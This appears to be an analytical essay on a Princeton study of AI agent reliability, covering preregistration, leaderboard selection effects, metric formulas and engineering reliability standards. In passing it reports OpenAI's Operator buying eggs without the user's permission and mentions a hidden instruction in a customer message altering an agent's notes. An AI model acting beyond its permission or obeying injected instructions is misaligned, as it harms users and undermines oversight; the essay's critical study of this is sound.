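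*Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025), which urges AI researchers to adopt preregistration, describes two large replication projects that give an idea of how much published research is unreliable. In psychology, researchers repeated 100 published studies. Only 36% of the replications gave a significant result in the same direction as the original, and the effects were about half as large. In cancer biology, researchers set out to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50, in which the effects were on average 85% smaller than first reported. None of the original cancer papers included a plan detailed enough for others to repeat the work.

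Selective reporting would produce shrinking effects like these, but so would small samples and mistakes. Neither project compared registered studies with unregistered ones, so they are evidence of a problem that preregistration might solve, but not evidence that it does. Søgaard and colleagues cite research that addresses preregistration more directly. Strømland found that greater reliance on preregistration improves estimates of effect sizes, while Bakker and colleagues have argued that registered plans still leave plenty of room for p-hacking. Both can be true because a plan restricts only the choices it specifies. For example, the plan "we will measure consistency" still allows many different metrics.

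Registering a plan in advance does not prevent calculation mistakes. In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that a country's growth falls by about two percentage points when its external debt reaches 60% of national income. Governments cited such findings to support spending cuts, as Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recount. Other economists who tried to reproduce the work found missing data and mistakes in the calculations. When they analysed the data correctly, the countries no longer followed a common trend. They found the mistakes by checking the work, which is also how four readers found the mistake in Princeton's outcome consistency formula.

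Researchers who have tried preregistration report that it adds stress and makes projects longer, though on the whole they still recommend it.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already have a safeguard that resembles preregistration. They set aside a test set, a portion of the data that the model never sees during training, and are supposed to use it once. This helps detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but it does not stop a researcher from trying several definitions of success and keeping the one that makes the model look best.

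*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with earlier research on predicting how widely social media posts spread. Using the same data, a model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, while a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. The first task is easy because very few posts reach ten re-posts, so a model that always predicts "no" is nearly always right. A researcher who tried both could report the first result as a success and leave out the second.

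The proposed form has two parts. Researchers complete the first before training any model, stating the question, the outcome to predict, the data, the metrics and the simpler methods they will compare against. They complete the second after training but before using the test set, describing the final model and saying whether anyone has already looked at the test data. The second part has a field for changes to the first, so researchers can revise their plans if they disclose the changes before seeing the final result.

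Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the preregistration form for a task that involved predicting depression among teenagers from survey answers. All the students named standard metrics, but some forgot to say whether they would report a score for each category or an average over all of them, which can change the result. One added this later in the form's field for changes. Another wanted to register two versions of the problem, which Hofman and colleagues would have accepted only with a rule for deciding how to report them.

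All but one of the students saw clear value in the form. But when asked what they would do if the test result disappointed them, half described steps that involved going back to the test data, and two thought they should be free to keep revising their plans. The sessions lasted 90 minutes, the organisers often had to remind students to commit themselves, and there was no comparison group working without the form. The study is good evidence that writing a plan makes people notice decisions they had overlooked, but it can't show how much bias the form removes.

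Few researchers in the field have taken up preregistration. There were workshops on it at a computer vision conference in 2019 and at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in 2020 and 2021. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the NeurIPS workshops as small and say that AI conferences and journals still did not require preregistration in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues therefore did more than their field required.

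### The sceptics' case

Choosing a metric in advance does not make it a good one. One of Hofman and colleagues' students registered a plan to fill gaps in the survey with the average answer and later concluded that the most common answer would work better, but kept to the plan. A fixed plan rules out changes that would improve the analysis along with those that would bias it. Registering the Princeton team's first formula for outcome consistency would not have corrected the mistake in it.

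In AI research, it is also unclear what counts as "in advance", because the benchmarks and many of the results are already public. In a clinical trial the line is easy to draw, since nobody has results before the first patient enrols. Søgaard and colleagues write most of their paper as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, and the sceptic imagines the Greek physician Hippocrates studying soldiers with head wounds. Hippocrates looks the soldiers over and sees which of his two theories is doing better before registering only that one. His plan is genuine and dated, but it isn't a prediction because he has already seen the evidence.

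The psychologist Mark Rubin, cited by Søgaard and colleagues, describes a subtler version. A researcher gets a surprising result, searches older papers and finds that somebody predicted it. The hypothesis existed before the experiment, but the researcher chose it afterwards. Something similar can happen with metrics borrowed from engineering. Engineers have used so many measures that a determined researcher can probably find a precedent for any metric.

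The Princeton team also started with relevant knowledge. Yao and colleagues had published results for repeated runs on τ-bench in 2024, and two of the team's members had worked on agent evaluation for years, so the team could have guessed before its first run that outcome consistency would look bad. This is no reason to distrust the team, since designing a sensible metric requires knowing how agents fail. But fixing metrics before the experiments is a weaker condition than fixing them before anyone has an idea of the answer, and the stronger condition is almost impossible to meet in this field.

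The sceptic in the dialogue also worries that preregistration could strengthen confirmation bias. People who have publicly predicted something have a reputation to protect, so they may interpret doubtful results in favour of their prediction. This is plausible, but the dialogue offers no data for it, and the one relevant event in the Princeton case is weak evidence against it. The authors had publicly predicted slow progress but still published a correction that could only raise their outcome consistency scores.

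His best argument is that negative results require more evidence than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it clearly does, but to show that it doesn't help, she would have to try every reasonable setting. "Reliability has improved only a little" is closer to a negative claim. With one fixed list of metrics, she can establish that a particular average of them rose by a small amount, but the broader claim requires trying other lists too, which is the purpose of multiverse analysis.

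If a team publishes the outcome of every run, readers can calculate their own metrics instead of relying on the team's selection. For choices about formulas and weights, this works at least as well as preregistration, because readers can correct a bad choice as well as detect a biased one. Preregistration is most useful for choices about what data to collect, because readers cannot recalculate results from a benchmark the team abandoned or from runs it discarded as faulty. It also shows whether the team predicted the headline result, which readers cannot determine from the published data.

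As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only where a false finding could do serious harm, and would let researchers relabel a study as exploratory if it departs from its plan. They argue that mistakes in most language research do little harm because other researchers soon correct them. The quick correction of the Princeton formula fits that argument. The case for preregistration is stronger when a bank uses a reliability score to decide whether an agent may move money, because customers could lose money before a reader reports an error in the formula.

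### Fixed metrics and hidden candidates

Public leaderboards are a good test of how much fixing a metric achieves on its own. The organisers choose and announce the metrics, and competitors can't change them. But competitors can still test many versions of a model in private and submit only the best. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on one platform before a release.

The best of many scores is usually too high, because a version can come first through luck as well as quality. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good and each score has a standard error of one point. If the errors are independent, the best score will be about two points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.46, the excess is about 1.5 points, and at 0.90 it is about 0.6. Versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the excess is smaller than for 27 unrelated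 models.

In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) assess published leads without knowing how many versions a company tried. For each lead, they calculate the largest number of hidden versions at which it would still count as statistical evidence that the company has a better model. This number depends on how similar the versions are, so they report a curve over different degrees of similarity. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

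The right correlation is hard to determine. Yang and Chen tested several variants of one small model on 1,319 school maths problems and 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions. Across all the questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of 0.90. But the leaderboard gives each test equal weight, and the shorter test has far more random error, so the maths problems contributed about 91% of the random variation in the combined score. The correlation between the variants' combined scores was only 0.46. It rose to 0.92 when the calculation treated the exam's subjects, rather than its individual questions, as the random sample.

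Correcting the false-positive calculation for Princeton's overlapping metrics requires the correlation between the random errors in two metrics. The correlation between the metrics across 15 agents is easy to calculate, but it describes how good and bad agents differ. The correlation between the errors could be much higher or lower.

Yang and Chen then checked 394 claims on a public leaderboard that one model was better than the model ranked just below it. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if nobody had tested hidden versions. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors. Of the three remaining claims, one lost its support if the company had tried as few as three versions. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most of this leaderboard, because sampling error alone undermines the ranking.

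They accuse no one, because the figure of 27 comes from a different platform and nobody outside the companies knows how many versions they tried. Everyone knew the metric beforehand, but the scores could still mislead because the competitors controlled what the organisers measured.

### What the Princeton team fixed

Rabanser and colleagues did not build the models they tested, so they had no private versions to choose from. But they chose which models to include and made many other decisions that a list of metrics does not cover.

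| Choice | What is known about its timing |
|---|---|
| The list of metrics | The authors say they finalised it before the experiments |
| The outcome consistency formula | Changed after the preprint's results came out |
| The weights in the aggregate score | Public since the preprint, and the same in the revised paper |
| Two extra metrics, for stable confidence and for handing over doubtful tasks | Computed, but outside both the twelve and the aggregate |
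| The models | 14 in the preprint, 15 in the revised paper |
| The period | 18 months in the preprint, 24 in the revised paper |

Only the authors' word supports the claim in the first row, though there is no sign that it is false. The blog post making the claim gives no date for the list and cites no registered plan. A dated file in the project's code repository would be useful evidence, although programmers can set such dates themselves. An entry in a third-party registry would be stronger.

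The metrics' names did not determine their formulas. To score an agent's mix of actions, the paper subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1, while Princeton's methodology page of March 2026 subtracts the square root of the divergence. If two runs have a divergence of 0.04, the paper's formula gives 0.96 and the page's gives 0.80. Either formula would fit a plan to measure "trajectory consistency".

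Discrimination has a similar gap. The formula printed in the paper counts only pairs in which the success got a strictly higher confidence rating than the failure, while the one on the methodology page also gives half credit for ties. For an agent that claims 90% confidence on every task, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 0.5, the level of chance. The paper describes its formula as equivalent to a standard measure that gives half credit, so the printed version is probably shorthand. But some of these agents seem to report almost the same confidence every time, so ties may be common, and the plan needs to specify how to treat them.

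Deciding in advance to measure "compliance" also leaves open which rules to check. The methodology page lists default rules about personal data, destructive operations, request limits and unnecessary access to data. On the airline tasks, the paper's judge checks a different set of four rules.

The team could have listed the two extra metrics as diagnostics from the start, added them later, or moved them out of the main list after seeing the scores. A dated plan would show which of these happened. Leaving out the metric for stable confidence probably did not help the slow-progress hypothesis. Agents that always report about 90% confidence would score close to 1 on it whether they were old or new, so including it would have made the aggregate rise more slowly.

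The preprint lists 14 models and the revised paper lists 15. Three of the 15, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are not in the preprint, so at least two of the earlier entries must have been removed. One of these was a version of GPT-5.2, which the preprint counted three times, at different levels of reasoning, and the revised paper counts twice.

Adding Claude 3 Haiku gave the trend a weaker starting point. Its Brier score on the airline tasks is 0.15 below that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was in the preprint. That difference alone lowers the aggregate by five points, so a series that begins with Claude 3 Haiku shows a larger rise in reliability. It also shows a larger rise in accuracy, because the older model's accuracy is 22 points lower. The new starting point weakens the claim that reliability has barely moved, but it widens the gap, in raw points, between the rise in accuracy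 and the rise in reliability. A researcher who wanted to favour the hypothesis would have had trouble deciding whether to add the model.

The early list did not fix the prediction either. The preprint lists four questions for its experiments: whether agents with similar accuracy differ in reliability, which dimensions are weakest, whether the results carry over from one benchmark to another, and whether larger models are more reliable. None of them concerns whether reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy over time, which is the first result the paper reports.

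The blog post describes slow reliability progress as the team's hypothesis but does not define "slow". It could mean that reliability gained fewer points than accuracy, that its shortfall shrank by a smaller proportion, or that it improved little by some absolute standard. A registered plan would have required the team to choose one meaning and say what result would prove them wrong.

To its credit, the preprint reports results that run against expectation. For most models, consistency on GAIA tasks rose or fell steadily with difficulty. The preprint explains that one might instead expect agents to be least consistent on tasks of medium difficulty, because they should always solve the easy ones and always fail the hard ones.

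### The preprint as an accidental registration

For newer models, the team has a much better safeguard against confirmation bias than it claims. Its preprint set out the twelve metrics and their weights before GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash came out, so it was in effect a public, dated plan for testing them. The team can't have chosen the metrics or weights to make these two models look bad.

Agent researchers can preregister a study for the next model because nobody has seen its results, even when the tasks are old. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* recommends this approach in its title. Public benchmarks usually lack unseen results, and the sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue complains that researchers could register only one honest study per dataset, because everyone knows the data after that.

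The published scores allow a rough test of the slow-progress hypothesis on these terms. The table shows what fraction of GPT-5.2's failures, and of its shortfall in reliability, had disappeared by GPT-5.5.

| | Failures fell by | Shortfall in reliability fell by |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 44% | 25% |
| τ-bench (airline) | 48% | 42% |

On GAIA, reliability clearly lagged behind accuracy, as predicted. On the airline tasks, the two improved at nearly the same rate, and with only 26 tasks the difference could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the prediction holds there.

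The test has weaknesses. The authors did not register a numerical prediction, and one of the eight formulas in the aggregate changed after the preprint. The comparison also required choosing a version of GPT-5.2 as the starting point, and the figures use the one without extended reasoning. If the authors' remark that GPT-5.5 is no more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor refers to the reasoning version, then reliability on GAIA did not improve from that starting point. Either version is a reasonable predecessor, and a plan written in March could have specified one.

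The team intends to publish a regular reliability index, so it could do deliberately what it did here by accident. Before each major model release, it could post the exact formulas and weights, name the older model it will use for comparison, and say what result would count as slow progress. It could also state a rule for which models to add and drop, such as adding every new flagship from three named companies. This would take an afternoon, and after several models had come out, the team would have a series of predictions that anyone could check.

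### How to change a plan honestly

A team that discovers a faulty formula in its plan ought to fix it. To judge whether the fault or the result prompted the change, readers need to know the old and new formulas, the reason for the change, its date, and what the team had already seen by then. Printing both sets of scores also helps. For Claude 3 Haiku on the airline tasks, it would have let readers see at once that the corrected formula made little difference.

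The reason for changing a metric matters most. Princeton's first formula gives zero to every task with mixed results, whatever the agent, so anyone can show that it was wrong without looking at the scores. Correcting an error like that gives little reason to suspect bias. If the team instead dropped fault robustness because nearly all agents score close to the maximum, the decision might be sensible, but the reason would come from the results. The team should then keep the original aggregate as its main finding and label the new one exploratory.

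Søgaard and colleagues give another argument for allowing this kind of relabelling. They imagine two researchers who both expect a certain technique to beat its rivals and find that another one wins. The first publishes the surprising result as if she had predicted it. The second keeps trying new datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. Both mislead their readers, but the first at least reports what happened. If researchers can say "we expected something else" and still get published, they have less reason to do either.

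One reviewer of the paper suggested going further and requiring an interim report before a team starts testing alternatives. A disappointing first result would then be public, so the team could not report only a better one. A team whose benchmark has a dashboard could do this easily by leaving the old version online with its date.

### Hiding the model names

A plan written in advance can miss problems that become visible only in real data. Blind analysis lets researchers check the data for such problems without seeing whether the results support the hypothesis. For example, physicists sometimes add a secret number to their measurements, settle every detail of the analysis, and then subtract the number to reveal the result.

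Hofman and colleagues used a simple form of blinding in their sessions. Before the students committed to a plan, they received the survey data with the outcome columns shuffled. They could see how many answers were missing and how the answers were distributed, but not which habits were associated with depression.

A reliability study could do the same. After the runs are complete, a colleague who takes no part in the analysis replaces each model's name with a random code and removes the release dates and company names. The analysts check the formulas, decide what to do about failed runs, and settle the weights. The colleague reveals which code belongs to which model only after the analysts have recorded these decisions in a dated file.

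Codes alone would not hide much, because analysts could soon guess from accuracy which agents are newer. An agent that solves 79% of GAIA is obviously more recent than one that solves 13%. The colleague should therefore also shuffle each metric's scores separately, so that the first row might combine one agent's calibration with another's robustness. The analysts could still see that most scores for fault robustness are near the maximum, but not whether newer agents do better on any metric.

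This would probably have exposed the faulty formula before the preprint came out. An analyst who looked at the scores for single tasks would have noticed that every one was exactly 0 or 1, which is strange for a measure of degree. An even easier check needs no real data. The team could have run its software on invented agents, such as one that succeeds in four of five runs on every task, and asked whether a consistency score of zero made sense.

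Shuffling destroys the relationships between metrics, so analysts can't use the shuffled data to check whether the Brier score merely follows accuracy. They would have to check this on a few models excluded from the main comparison, such as older ones they have already studied. The records of individual runs are also hard to disguise. Rabanser and colleagues noticed that newer Claude models take many more actions on difficult tasks, and anyone who knows this could recognise those models without seeing their names. People who check the safety judge's verdicts would have to read those records, so they would be only partly blinded at best.

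Blinding also can't affect the choice of benchmarks, prompts and injected faults, because the team has to make those choices before there are any data to hide. They need a dated plan and a reason that outsiders can examine. The Princeton study's reason is the agreement among safety-critical industries, so the strength of its justification depends heavily on whether those industries really agree.

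## Whether engineering fields supply a common list

Rabanser and colleagues argue that aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and process control (the running of refineries, chemical plants and similar facilities) share four concerns despite their different technology. If each industry developed these concerns independently, a team studying AI agents had little freedom to pick dimensions that suited its hypothesis. Checking this requires reading the engineering standards, starting with what engineers mean by reliability, which differs from what the Princeton study measures.

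### The classical definition

Classical reliability is the probability that a system operates without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If a system handles $K$ requests an hour and each one fails independently with the same small probability $p$, its classical reliability over $t$ hours is

$$R(t)=(1-p)^{Kt}\approx e^{-Kpt}$$

An agent that handles ten requests an hour and fails one in 200 has a 67% chance of completing an eight-hour day without a failure.

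*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, explains why it makes sense to give software a failure probability. Software does not wear out, and a program either meets its specification or doesn't. But it receives varying inputs from its environment, and it fails whenever one of them triggers a fault. The failure rate therefore depends on which inputs arrive and how often. Engineers call the distribution of these inputs and the operating conditions the operational profile.

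The profile matters a great deal when comparing the earlier agents A and B. A succeeds 80% of the time on every kind of request, while B always fails on two kinds out of ten and always succeeds on the rest. If all ten kinds are equally common, each agent has an 80% chance of handling the next request and an 11% chance of handling ten random requests in a row. Their classical reliability is therefore identical, even though the Princeton consistency metrics are designed to distinguish such agents. If the two kinds that B fails on make up half the requests, B's success rate falls to 50% and A's stays at 80%.

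Calculating classical reliability requires a definition of failure, an operational profile, and the operating conditions under which the figure holds. Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that none of the three is yet well defined for AI agents, and note that nobody has properly classified the ways agents fail.

Engineering concepts such as specifications and operating conditions are hard to apply to AI agents. When a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought some for $31.43 without his permission. Whether it failed the task depends on whether the specification limited it to finding eggs. An aircraft maker can state operating conditions as a range of temperatures, but an agent on the open web encounters sites that change from week to week. The operational profile of a general assistant also shifts as people discover what it is good at.

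The problem is smaller for agents with a narrow job. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, defined reliability as the probability that a system plans and carries out a successful response to each request before a deadline. They recognised that planning programs can fail because of the way they work, even after programmers have removed every bug. An airline could use a similar definition for its customer-service agent, since the airline has written policies and records of past calls. The classical definition is much harder to apply to the open-ended web research in GAIA.

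### Which industries support which dimensions

None of these industries publishes a list consisting of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed engineering practices and sorted them under those headings. The table shows where they give an example.

| Industry | Consistency | Robustness | Predictability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Flight software that behaves deterministically | Tests at extreme temperatures and under vibration | Hazard classes with target probabilities | At most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours |
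| Nuclear power | Fixed response times for safety systems | | Models of possible failures | Estimates of health and economic damage |
| Process control | Steady control loops | Studies of how deviations spread | | Stricter development where failure does more harm |
| Cars | | Tests with failed sensors and bad weather | | |
| Railways | Predictable signalling | | | |

Only aviation has an example under all four headings. The blanks for other fields are gaps in the survey, since nuclear engineers certainly test equipment for earthquakes and car makers certainly consider how badly a fault could injure someone. A longer survey could probably fill every cell. But the headings are broad enough to cover most of what safety engineers do, so a full table would be only moderate evidence that these four are the natural ones.

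Aviation's hazard classes and nuclear risk assessment each appear under both predictability and safety. In its original field, each is a single analysis in which engineers list what can go wrong, estimate how likely it is and work out how bad it would be. The Princeton team split this analysis between the two dimensions, although nothing in the engineering sources requires it. The team then included predictability in the aggregate score and left safety out.

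One of the examples is also doubtful. According to the paper's main table, a NASA investigation of software-related unintended acceleration in Toyota cars led to a recall. But NASA reported in 2011 that it had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous acceleration, and Toyota's large recalls were for floor mats and sticking pedals. Car makers do test for robustness, but this case is not evidence of it.

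### Shared ancestry

The fields in what the preprint calls a "convergence across independent fields" are not fully independent, because several work from versions of the same standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission published IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, in the late 1990s, and committees in other industries adapted it. A poster from PR electronics, a Danish maker of industrial instruments, lists the process, car, rail and nuclear versions.

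| Standard | Industry | Relation to IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | Process control | Applies its framework |
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Adapts it for road vehicles |
| EN 50128 | Railway software | Interprets it for railways |
| IEC 61513 | Nuclear power | Interprets its general requirements for nuclear plants |
| IEEE 603 | Nuclear power, mainly in the United States | Separate and older |
| DO-178C and DO-160 | Aviation software and equipment | Separate tradition |

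Agreement among the process, car and rail standards is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a single standard would be. Nuclear power counts separately here because the Princeton examples come from IEEE 603 and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not from IEC 61513. The five industries therefore represent about three traditions, though this count is rough because some practices in the process industry, such as its studies of deviations, are older than IEC 61508.

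The three traditions have also borrowed from one another. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones, for the Minuteman missile in the early 1960s. Boeing adopted them for aircraft, and nuclear engineers used them in the 1970s. The agreement between the traditions is therefore weaker evidence than if each had discovered the method separately, but it still has some value because each industry kept the method after trying it on its own equipment.

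The traditions disagree on whether to express the reliability of software as a number. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* compares their positions. Aviation's DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability from development data, because its committee did not trust the results. IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, in which engineers run software on randomly chosen inputs and estimate its failure rate, and recommends it most strongly for the most critical systems. A team that wants to score agents can borrow aviation's concerns but will find little there on how to calculate a score.

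### From the standards to the metrics

Even where an industry supports a dimension, the Princeton metric may measure something else under the same heading.

| Dimension | What engineers require | What the agent metrics measure | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same correct output from the same input, within a set time | Agreement between runs in outcome, actions and resource use | Agents get full marks for outcome consistency if they always fail |
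| Robustness | Acceptable performance throughout a stated range of conditions | The share of normal accuracy that survives three kinds of change | Nobody has stated the range |
| Predictability | A list of possible failures with estimated probabilities | How well the agent's own confidence matches its results | Engineers' knowledge of the system becomes the system's rating of itself |
| Safety | Risk below a limit set for each hazard | How often the agent breaks rules and how severe a judge thinks the harm is | There is no limit to pass or fail |

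The consistency requirement for flight software is essentially all or nothing, since software that gives a different output in one run out of five is not deterministic. The preprint's faulty formula for outcome consistency, which scored a task 1 if all its runs agreed and 0 otherwise, happened to match this requirement better than the corrected formula does. The correction was still right, because the metric was meant to measure the degree of consistency. But a team that looked only at aviation could have defended either formula.

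**Robustness.** Process engineers use a hazard and operability study to decide systematically what to test. They apply a set of guide words to each flow or signal in a plant. The list in a safety manual from Pepperl+Fuchs, a German maker of industrial sensors, includes "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late".

Applying the same words to the Princeton fault test would reveal faults it leaves out. In 90% of its injected faults, the tool times out, refuses the request or returns an obvious error. In the other 10%, the response is incomplete, malformed or empty. None of the seven fault types is a normal-looking response with the wrong contents. Under "more", a tool might report a $600 fare as $6,000, and under "reverse", it might list a cancelled flight as confirmed. An agent can't handle these faults by retrying, so they would test whether it detects the error. They might also distinguish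 between agents better than the current faults, on which most agents score close to the maximum.

**Predictability** is the dimension that differs most from its engineering source. Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor could fail and estimate the probability of each. The Princeton metrics instead compare an agent's stated confidence with its actual results, so an agent could score well even if its engineers had no idea how it might fail. Engineers could also understand the failures of an agent whose confidence ratings are useless, as with agent B, whose two weak spots a manager can find by testing.

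Rabanser and colleagues connect the two through safe modes, in which a machine reduces its functions when uncertainty becomes too great. This is a reasonable link, but engineers already have a closer equivalent. Many safety devices test themselves, and the IEC 61508 family uses a measure called diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that these self-tests detect:

$$\text{DC}=\frac{\lambda_{\text{detected}}}{\lambda_{\text{detected}}+\lambda_{\text{undetected}}}$$

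Each $\lambda$ is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. For an agent, one could count the failed tasks it flags by giving a confidence below some threshold. If it fails 20 tasks and flags 12 of them, its coverage is 60%.

An agent that always claims 90% confidence would never fall below an 80% threshold, so its diagnostic coverage would be zero regardless of its accuracy, while its Brier score would rise with its accuracy. Diagnostic coverage would still give 100% to an agent that flags every task, so engineers have to count false alarms separately. But borrowing the diagnostic coverage formula as well as the heading would have avoided the dependence on accuracy that accounts for much of the aggregate's rise.

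The **safety** metric is closer to its source. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* explains that the standard, like the Princeton safety score, combines the probability of harm with its severity. The standard's definition does not specify how to combine them, so multiplying them is the Princeton team's choice.

The study misstates the numerical standard it cites. According to the paper, SIL 4, the strictest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, requires a probability of dangerous failure below $10^{-5}$. In the table printed by Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 4 covers probabilities from $10^{-5}$ up to $10^{-4}$ for protective functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. The upper limit is therefore one failure in 10,000 demands, and the paper gives the lower limit, one in 100,000, in its place. Functions that plants use more often have limits set per hour instead.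 The error does not affect any agent's score.

A larger difference is that a SIL applies to a protective function, such as a valve that closes when the pressure gets too high, and not to the whole plant. The equivalent for an airline's agent would be a separate check that blocks refunds above $500 until a supervisor approves them. The Princeton metrics assess how often the agent itself breaks the rules, but an engineer working to IEC 61508 would also want to know how often the check fails when the agent breaks them.

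### Other ways to divide the subject

The best-known general scheme in computing comes from Algirdas Avizienis and three colleagues, whose *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004) Rabanser and colleagues cite. Its main heading is dependability, which has five attributes:

- availability, or readiness to provide correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
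- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences
- integrity, or the absence of improper changes to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo repairs and modifications

This scheme lists reliability and safety as separate attributes at the same level, whereas the Princeton study makes safety a part of reliability. Robustness is a secondary attribute, meaning dependability with respect to external faults. The scheme does not include consistency or self-reported confidence as attributes.

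Rabanser and colleagues discuss this list in their appendix and acknowledge that they leave some of it out. None of their twelve metrics covers availability, integrity or maintainability. An airline would care about all three, because its agent might be unreachable on the busiest day of the year, a hidden instruction in a customer's message might alter the agent's stored notes, or a fix for one refund error might cause another. The study deliberately excludes attacks, which partly explains why integrity is missing, but there is no similar reason for leaving out maintainability.

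*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four Princeton dimensions and adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability would distinguish an agent that deletes a database with a backup from one that deletes the only copy. The Princeton paper mentions rollback and recovery as topics for future research. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* and the 2004 taxonomy both draw on reliability engineering, but neither arrives at exactly the four Princeton dimensions.

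Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection to putting safety under reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that they are different properties and that a system can have either without the other. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software followed the requirements its programmers had been given, but it treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The parts had worked as specified, and their interaction caused the accident.

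An agent can likewise be reliable but unsafe. One that always accepts a booking reference as proof of identity could give the same result on every run, handle any wording and be rightly confident of completing the task. It would also let a thief who guessed booking references change other people's flights. Conversely, an agent that gives up and calls a supervisor whenever a request looks unusual fails often but does little damage.

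The Princeton team's practice fits Leveson's view better than its terminology does. The team leaves safety out of its aggregate score and warns that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent may still pursue goals its user never intended. Calling the whole scheme "dependability" would have avoided this part of the dispute, but it would have made the missing attributes more obvious.

A US National Academies report on dependable software instead recommends that developers make explicit claims about their own system, separate the crucial properties from the merely desirable ones, and state prominently their assumptions about the system's surroundings. For example, a company building a refund agent might claim that the agent never pays an unverified caller, and would then have to produce evidence for that claim. The company could use a common list of dimensions as a reminder of what to consider,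 but not to determine which claims were crucial.

### What testing can establish

Engineering also sets limits on what anyone can conclude from a clean test. If an agent breaks no rules in $n$ independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Even if the 130 airline runs in the Princeton protocol were independent, an agent that committed no violations in them could still have a true violation rate of 2.3%, which would soon produce violations at a busy airline.

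| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2.3% of runs break a rule | 130 runs |
| Fewer than 1% do | 299 runs |
| Fewer than one in 10,000 (the SIL 4 limit) | About 30,000 runs |
| Fewer than one in 100,000 (the study's figure for SIL 4) | About 300,000 runs |
| Fewer than one failure per billion hours | About 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

The 2.3% bound is too low for the real test because five attempts at the same task are not independent. In the extreme case where all five always have the same result, the 130 runs provide no more information than 26, and the bound rises to 10.9%.

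The last row is the aviation target that the Princeton study cites for safety. Butler and Finelli worked through an even stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. So no one runs flight software to measure whether it meets the target.

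Their paper also rules out the obvious shortcuts, such as fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment they describe, a program's probability of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. A line fitted to these results suggests that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years.

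The reason is that each fix makes the next fault harder to find. In this program, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the next failure took about four times as long to appear. Rabanser and colleagues expect each tenfold reduction in agents' unreliability to be as hard as the one before. If developers find problems by waiting for agents to fail, each tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as much testing as the last, and that forecast is too optimistic. But developers can also train a better model without finding faults one by one, so the comparison with this program may be too pessimistic.

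Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million executions and their failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli recount that John Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A company that has three agents vote on each refund faces the same problem. Rabanser and colleagues point out in their research agenda that agents often share training data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

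Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reached a similar conclusion to Butler and Finelli's in the same year. In a 2011 newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini half-jokingly describe aviation's answer as demanding a tiny failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove the software meets it, and certifying the software by an insufficient method instead. Defenders of aviation's approach reply that if nobody can demonstrate the number, regulators are right not to ask for a demonstration.

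IEC 61508 recommends stricter development practices at higher integrity levels, but Littlewood and Strigini note that its users still could not agree on what following those practices proves about the finished system. They propose that engineers state both a claim and their confidence in it. If that confidence is too low, society can decide to accept a weaker requirement, which is a political decision about acceptable risk and should be presented as one.

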